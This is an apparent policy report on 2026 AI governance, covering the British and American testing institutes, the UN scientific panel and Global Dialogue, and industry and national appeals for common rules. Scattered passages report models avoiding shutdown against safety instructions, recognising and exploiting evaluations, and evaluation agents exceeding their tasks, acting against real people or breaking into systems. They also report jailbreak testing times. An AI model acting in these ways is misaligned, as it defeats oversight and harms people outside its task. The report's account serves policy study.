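NIST describes the improvements developers make after its tests as voluntary. If officials found a serious danger and the developer disagreed, the institute would have to persuade the company or ask another part of government to act. The US Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 using export controls, which are unrelated to the testing agreements.

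Voluntary testing by the British institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute also measures how long its staff need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. Between two generations of models, this time rose from minutes to several hours, or roughly 40-fold, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system tested was still vulnerable. It is also hard to tell how much of this improvement is due to the institute, because developers were strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons while it was advising them.

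### The British and American institutes

The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, part of the standards agency NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2025 and 2026.

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing, with a focus on national security and international competition |
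| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Agreements | Voluntary arrangements with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026 |
| Work reported | More than 30 systems studied by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026 |
| Main areas | Cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people | Cyber security, biological and chemical weapons, and the abilities and security of foreign models |

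The budgets can be compared, but the figures for completed work cannot, because one system can go through several evaluations. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts American spending at about one-eighth of British spending, although the United States has far more frontier developers.

The British list of risks is also wider. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) includes human influence, such as how well a chatbot can change people's opinions. Britain's AI Security Institute has also compared open models with closed ones. It reports that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to judge roughly how soon a dangerous cyber ability that appears in a closed model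 will reach an open one, which nobody can recall.

The government hired a director for the American centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political appointees could soften or suppress findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

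Both outcomes are possible, but the loss of published reports makes political interference harder to detect. Tanner and colleagues also found it unclear whether the early access that Trump's Executive Order 14409 offers the government would be part of the centre's testing or separate from it. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the centre harder to close or neglect, but it would not by itself require developers to submit their models.

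A small centre also has to rely on others to build its tests. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale built it through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Such partnerships can bring in expertise that the government lacks. But Scale sells services to AI developers, and Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Officials who use the benchmark therefore need to check for themselves that it measures the right things.

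### What changed when the institutes dropped "safety"

Both institutes were originally called the AI Safety Institute. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in February 2025, and the American government dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June.

British ministers said their institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. The institute kept its staff and continued to test frontier models and research loss of control. Severe risks had been its main concern from the start, so the new name confirmed its choice of subjects more than it changed its daily work. But the change made the institute less likely to take up discrimination, which critics of the early summits had wanted governments to address.

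The American change went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a break with regulation. He told the centre to guard against "burdensome" foreign rules for American technology and to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden weaknesses. An agency with these instructions is partly an advocate for the industry it tests. Even so, the centre stayed within NIST, continued to test for help with cyberattacks and weapons, and kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic. It has since renegotiated both companies' agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

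The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name matches Trump's September 2026 order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes.

The institutes' international network also changed its name. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its members still run joint tests and compare methods, and China is still not a member. The new name suits a group that includes the Trump administration, because governments can agree on how to measure an AI system's ability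 without agreeing on how much of it is dangerous. For the same reason, the network is unlikely to produce the common thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul.

Britain also influences tests that it does not run. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free evaluation software, Inspect, as do independent evaluators. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a design flaw could affect many countries' tests at once. In 2026 the AI Security Institute announced closer work with Germany and with Australia's AI safety institute.

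### The interruption in British access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An administration official said the US should go first "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

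Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model there. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

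Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned. That is the time between the first press report of the request and the report of its withdrawal, so the interruption may have been longer. Though brief, it showed that the institute depends on the goodwill of both the developers and the government where they are based, a weakness that Britain's larger budget and experienced staff could not fix.

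In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The gaps include the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt a deployment. The committee also found that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. It wants the government to make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them.

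A legal right to test models would solve only part of the problem. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but most leading developers are based in the United States or China. If the US government ordered an American company to withhold a model from British testers and the British government demanded access, the company might delay its British launch. The law would still help, because a company could no longer refuse access and keep selling in Britain as before.

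Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that the institute should rely less on early access and do more to support British testing firms and research on verification, meaning ways to check what AI developers and their systems are doing. This would protect it against another interruption. But verification research cannot replace examining a new model before its release, particularly when the developer's own tests are the only other evidence.

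### Models that are harder to monitor

Pre-release access matters partly because some changes are visible only to testers who examine successive models. In May 2026 the British institute warned that AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate, and it then tracked this in its tests of unreleased models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

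The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in those tests less reassuring, though it does not prove that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. The same general problem had also become a concern for a regulator by November, when the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about it. It is unclear whether the institute's May warning prompted the Commission's question.

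Government testing carries its own risks. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone outside their task and used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) records that it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reviewing how it designs evaluations. The incident is a reason not to assume that a test is safer because a government runs it, but developers and other institutes can learn from the institute's public account of the failure.

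### Who chooses the research priorities

Governments can also shape the agenda by paying for research that companies might neglect. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

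The institute's researchers wrote the fund's list of priorities, which spans fields from computer science to economics and cognitive science. Outside advisers include Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Canada's AI safety institute and several charities contributed money or support, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies help pay for the work, but a government body decides what research to ask for. This is better for independence than direct company grants, although researchers who hope for later funding may still hesitate to criticise a sponsor. The fund is small compared with the cost of developing a single leading model.

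Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce and should do work that others cannot. Their concern about staff time is fair, but few other public funders have people who test unreleased models and can recognise which research questions those models raise.

Singapore took a broader approach. In April 2025 its government brought together more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries, including the United States and China. The resulting Singapore Consensus, published that May, sorts technical research into three areas:

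- assessing risks, for example by developing better measurements of dangerous abilities;
- building systems that are trustworthy from the start;
- controlling systems after release, through monitoring and ways to intervene.

A committee of scientists wrote the text and revised it after comments from participants. Its members included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University in Beijing. They looked for work that rivals have reason to cooperate on, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information. A better method for measuring risk, for instance, gives no company much commercial advantage. This helps explain how Americans and Chinese could agree on a list while their governments disagreed about rules. The consensus has no budget and is not binding.

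### How the International AI Safety Report is written

More than 30 people, led by Bengio, wrote the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Staff from the British institute and from Mila, an AI research centre in Quebec, ran the secretariat.

The draft went through two stages of review. Specialists outside the team commented on early versions. A combined draft then went to three groups:

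1. an advisory panel of people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations;
2. senior researchers, including critics of some claims about AI as well as people worried about extreme risk;
3. companies and civil society groups.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all commented on the International AI Safety Report, as did the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. No Chinese developer is listed as a company reviewer, but two Tsinghua professors were senior advisers and China nominated a member of the advisory panel. The United States is not listed among the panel's countries, though many American researchers took part.

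Reviewers of the International AI Safety Report could object to a passage but could not veto it, because the writers jointly had full discretion over the content. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later. Bengio's team can work faster and does not have to soften a sentence to satisfy one country, but governments have not committed to accepting its conclusions.

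The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Its stated purpose is to bring together scientific evidence for policymakers, and its advisory panel does not endorse any approach to regulation. The restriction is also practical, because China, the EU and India would probably disagree about how to respond to a risk even if they agreed that it existed. The UN's scientific panel on AI follows the same rule because its leaders believe that recommendations would politicise its evidence.

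The *International AI Safety Report* makes no recommendations, but its choice of subjects can still affect the agenda. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The team made this change after consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel, which has a much wider remit. Readers can find some of the dropped subjects elsewhere, but a minister who reads only this report will get a narrower view of AI's dangers than the 2025 edition gave.

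The report's choice of categories has apparently influenced lawmakers. Tanner and colleagues report that the incident reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw on the report and on the state's own expert study. Participants at their July 2026 meeting also said that the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects appears in Chinese AI law. The remarks are anonymous, and similar wording does not prove that legislators took the idea from the report.

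Many of these documents share contributors. Bengio, for example, also worked on the Singapore Consensus and the EU's code of practice. This overlap can make scientific advice more consistent across countries, but it also makes agreement between the documents weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### Company frameworks and missing evidence in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They see this as an expansion of industry commitments, but note that most risk management remains voluntary and only a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

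The International AI Safety Report describes the main difficulty for governments as an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities improve quickly, while evidence about the resulting dangers arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Researchers have many examples of AI-generated scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but even for these harms there is little systematic data on frequency or severity.

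Governments cannot rely on pre-release tests to fill these gaps. Besides recognising tests, models increasingly exploit loopholes in them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. Participants in the July meeting wanted more data on how models behave in use, and more independent evaluators besides the government institutes. To get such data, governments will have to negotiate with developers or pass laws that require it.

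## The United Nations panel and dialogue

Most countries have no institute that can test a frontier model, and only 28 took part in the first AI summit. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly gave the rest a part in the discussion by creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all 193 member states, though neither body can make rules for developers.

### How the two bodies work

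UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), contains the rules for both the panel and the dialogue.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity | Member states, with companies, researchers and campaign groups |
| Who chooses | The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them | The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, who pick the main topics |
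| How long it runs | The first members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 | Up to two days a year, with sessions arranged for 2026 and 2027 |
| What it produces | An annual report, and briefs on particular subjects | A summary by the co-chairs |
| What it may not do | Prescribe policy or cover military AI | Cover military AI; it has no power to bind anyone |

The Secretary-General had to hold an open call for candidates and weigh expertise, geography and gender. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. The United States and China each have two members. The Assembly had passed the resolution without a vote, but it appointed the members, drawn from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

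Governments had disagreed about how much control they should have over the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Developing countries had reason to worry that if experts were chosen for technical reputation alone, most would come from the places where companies build AI. But governments that can guide a panel can also steer it away from subjects they find awkward. Under the final rules, governments can nominate candidates and vote on the list, but the resolution gives them no role in approving the panel's reports.

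### What the panel found

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about three months after its first meeting. It covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and farming;
- the economy;
- security, infrastructure and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and children's safety;
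- management and governance.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. There is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will obey its instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The panel's evidence on cyberattacks is more concrete. It cites a test in which AI agents try to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws. The best models of early 2026 succeeded 83.1% of the time, up from 22.6% a year earlier. The panel also found that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to make and use dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Because of the military exclusion, the panel treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate wherever the military domain is involved.

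The panel also criticised developers' control over their own thresholds and tests. It contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which go through independent assessment, and concluded that assurance about AI depends largely on "developer goodwill".

The report makes no formal policy recommendations. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, wanted it that way, and the resolution required the panel to be "non-prescriptive". But some of the panel's statements come close to recommendations. It wrote that AI agents require action, that legal liability and incident reporting need to take account of them, and that a UN platform is "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, developers and scientists. A government that wants independent testing or a larger UN role can easily quote the report in support.

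### The dispute over the panel's independence

The day after the Geneva session ended, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that the panel was asking readers to take its independence on trust. The panel's report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. The critics stressed that these omissions were not evidence of improper influence. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

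The critics also objected to the report's contents. The panel is supposed to document scientific disagreement, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that no member has to endorse every point. The report warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models, yet draws on evidence from developers and groups close to them. It does not explain how the panel chose its priorities, which the critics thought put frontier AI and catastrophe ahead of harms from existing systems.

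The preliminary report partly answers this criticism, though it was written before the criticism appeared. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel had full discretion over the text, and the staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on its content. These safeguards are a fairly good defence against the suspicion that governments edited the findings. They are a weaker defence against the suspicion that governments set the panel's agenda, because the panel also wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks" from member states. They do not cover financial ties.

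The complaint about priorities seems overstated, since the report gives whole chapters to human rights, children and neglected languages. The complaint about interests is harder to dismiss. Resolution 79/325 already requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, so the panel could publish those declarations without collecting much new information. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations. They also want a standing committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict, and pooled funding so that no donor's money pays for a particular report.

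### The first session in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. About 30 member states were therefore apparently absent, although the meeting was open to all.

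The sessions covered four themes: AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights with human oversight. Secretary-General António Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech, although the dialogue cannot deal with military AI. The European Commission's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

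The United States sent a working-level delegation. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. This fits the Trump administration's rejection of "global governance" at the New Delhi summit. American officials could attend without contradicting that position, because nothing said in Geneva would bind their government.

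The co-chairs wrote a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence"; governments did not negotiate a declaration. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that the first area includes the need to build countries' capacity, not only their access to AI, and that the second covers persistent gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions. The summary gives the co-chairs' impression of what delegates agreed on, so no government has to accept it.

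Tanner and colleagues report that experts who met later that month were divided about the result. Several saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others thought the discussion had been too abstract.

### What 1,500 submissions showed

Before the Geneva session, the UN spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

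The ranking probably comes from a question that asked respondents to choose up to four of the dialogue's seven themes. The question appears in the submission from the OECD (2026) and in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which lists all seven:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- capacity-building;
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
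- making different countries' rules work together;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

If the ranking does come from this question, the UN based it on how often each group chose each theme, and respondents did not rank the themes themselves. If 90 out of 100 governments had chosen capacity-building and 88 had chosen safety, for example, capacity-building would come first even though nearly every government also wanted action on safety. The size of the gap matters more than the order, but the published accounts don't give it.

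The form's wording also matters, because it asked which themes were priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". A ministry might choose capacity-building because it can act on training and computing power, even if it considers a frontier model built abroad more dangerous. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is also broad enough to cover both an unreliable medical chatbot and a biological weapon. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society group, chose safety and cited the growing evidence of harm in the *International AI Safety Report*.

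The respondents were also volunteers, not a representative sample of any group. The ranking is still useful evidence of a difference in emphasis, especially as capacity also featured prominently in the co-chairs' summary of Geneva. But the ranking does not show that governments consider severe risk unimportant.

### The view from states without frontier developers

The government of a country with no frontier AI developer still has to decide which foreign systems its hospitals, schools and banks should use. To decide well, it needs people who can test those systems under local conditions.

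Some of that testing is safety work. The UN panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Safeguards designed around American users could miss a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. An evaluator in California is unlikely to look for these problems, so a country that asks for its own evaluators is asking for safety work that addresses the risks its people face.

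Dependence on foreign developers is another concern. During the hold on Fable 5, users everywhere lost access and foreign governments had no say. Local computing power and open models reduce that dependence because a developer cannot withdraw them.

The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance. Guterres has argued that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Countries have less reason to accept a list of dangers that they had no part in choosing.

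None of this is a reason to leave severe risk to others, because the panel found that the Global South is especially vulnerable to misuse, with fewer means to limit the damage. Capacity-building can also mean little more than finding new customers. During the week of the Geneva session, a commission convened by the UN's telecommunications agency held its first meeting, with heads of state and executives from companies including Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its priority was connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That would be valuable and would also enlarge the market for chips and cloud services, but it would not help any government judge a frontier model. States that want influence over safety decisions would gain more from trained evaluators and a right to examine models than from cheaper access.

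### Two appeals from UN officials

On 14 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to governments and frontier AI companies about what he called "unprecedented risks" from AI. CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that he urged both to act quickly. Türk cannot compel either to act, but by writing to the companies directly he treated them as decision-makers alongside states.

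Guterres went further at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, when he asked member states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

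Countries do not have to choose between AI capacity and safety, and participants at the Barbados summit sought both. They called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

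Only member states can create the framework Guterres described. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press them for most of the year he set. The July experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open models. One of them thought the UN was better suited to coordinating existing institutions than to creating new frameworks.

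### What the second session can decide

The dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. The United Nations page for the dialogue lists the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, apparently as the next co-chairs. Their task will be more demanding than their predecessors' because Resolution 79/325 requires them to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Delegates will also have the panel's next annual report.

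An agreed list of priorities could influence which subjects governments take up later. It could include independent testing or a common definition of a serious incident, but governments could instead settle on skills and computing power and leave out severe risk, as they did in New Delhi. Reluctant states, including the United States, are well placed to weaken a text that needs general agreement.

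The second session cannot set a binding threshold, inspect a model or order a developer to do anything. It also cannot extend the dialogue. The common understandings will go to a wider UN review of digital policy during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. The panel's members have terms until February 2029, but the dialogue has no third session arranged.

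## How developers asked governments for common rules in 2026

Between June and November 2026, the heads of leading AI companies argued for common international rules at a G7 summit, the UN Security Council and a meeting of leaders in Paris. Most of these companies are American, but the US government did not want a new international structure for AI.

### The lunch in Évian

G7 leaders and guests from several other countries had lunch with AI executives in Évian, France, on 17 June. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but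 make it enforceable* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked countries to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning they should avoid conflicting rules. Altman also told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine".

Five days earlier, the US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Howard Lutnick, who signed that order, was at the lunch. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, which had proposed the forum, told reporters afterwards that countries and companies had agreed on the idea. He said he hoped common standards would help secure continued access to frontier models, which was also in foreign governments' interest.

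Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and which he once chaired. The board coordinates financial regulators but relies on its members to carry out its recommendations. A similar body for AI would leave enforcement to national governments, and the United States has no federal regulator for frontier models.

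American leadership would also have commercial effects. If a company's own tests become the international standard, its products are already built to pass them, while its competitors have to adapt. This could put the French developer Mistral at a disadvantage, although its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was also at the lunch. Chinese developers would have no part in a forum for democracies.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argued in a piece for Brookings that the G7 should accept the companies' offer, but that governments and civil society should help write the standards and the standards should be enforceable. He thought the companies' concern about conflicting national rules was legitimate, but that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem while letting governments appear to act. He also wanted audited standards for how companies treat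 others, such as whether they give application developers fair access to models and computing power.

Wheeler cited two precedents from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries that ignore them. The Basel III rules set how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Both show that an international standard can have force without a treaty if governments punish those who ignore it. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to exclude a developer from major markets, which the EU can already do under its AI Act. But Wheeler's standards deal mainly with competition, so they would not set a limit on how much a model may help with a biological weapon. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, though his proposal would place new duties on both.

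### A resignation, a call to slow down and a lawsuit

AI companies went further over the summer. At the start of August, Knudsen (2026) reported in *KI-gigantene vil trekke i bremsene* that they had signed a mass appeal for state regulation.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that governments would have intervened if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)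 reported that Støre was already in close contact with colleagues abroad.

Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". By 22 September both he and Altman had called for slower AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would lose its position to a less careful rival. Anthropic had cited the problem of falling behind such rivals when it dropped its general promise to pause.

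On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The legal problem comes from the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to hold back better products, customers get less than competition would have given them. A safety motive does not necessarily excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the court held that anyone who wanted an exception to the law should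 ask Congress.

The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Any company may slow down on its own, and executives who publicly favour the same policy have not necessarily agreed to carry it out. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has also generally protected companies that lobby government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. AI companies therefore take a much smaller legal risk by asking governments to slow everyone down than by agreeing among themselves to slow down.

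Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. He was probably right about much of that work, because members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about vulnerabilities without agreeing on when to release their models. A waiver would matter more for an agreement on the pace of development.

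In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which conversations officials consider acceptable without giving companies legal cover for a cartel. But it would not stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September, and only Congress could reliably protect the companies from such suits.

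### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal on 21 September, as the UN General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches was about to begin. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the text. The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and made three requests:

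1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

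In the first request, the leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing, but a test that a company imposes on itself is voluntary. The governments that signed could make testing compulsory in their own markets, but the text does not commit them to doing so.

The proposed institution would have more to do than any existing UN body on AI. Its most original task would be to convene states whenever a model crosses a threshold, so governments could discuss a dangerous model without waiting for the next summit. The leaders did not say who would set the thresholds, and they did not propose giving the institution the power to stop a developer. It would need information from inside AI companies to know when a model had crossed a threshold.

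Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at launch, including Finland's president and prime minister. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also reports 20 countries. A day later, The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21, perhaps because another country had joined the appeal, which remained open.

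The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, so support extended beyond rich Western countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the United States and China, the signatories had little direct authority over the companies that build the most capable models, although many of those companies want to sell in the signatories' markets. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20.

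### The Security Council meeting

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September. Three of the four people who briefed the council ran AI companies: Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio. At the council's AI debate a year earlier, the speakers who briefed it were António Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer science professor, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

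Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out what each speaker wanted:

| Speaker | Main concern | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Keeping advanced AI under meaningful human control | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing threats |
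| Amodei | Biological weapons and loss of control | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to verify commitments, and common testing standards |
| Delangue | Unequal access to powerful AI | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did, and more use of open-source tools |

All four wanted better information about incidents, so this is the most promising subject for an early agreement. Delangue's version would be the most demanding for developers. An OpenAI agent had broken into his company, Hugging Face, in July, and a full record of the agent's actions would help victims more than a summary by its developer. His support for open-source tools is also in the company's interest, because it hosts them.

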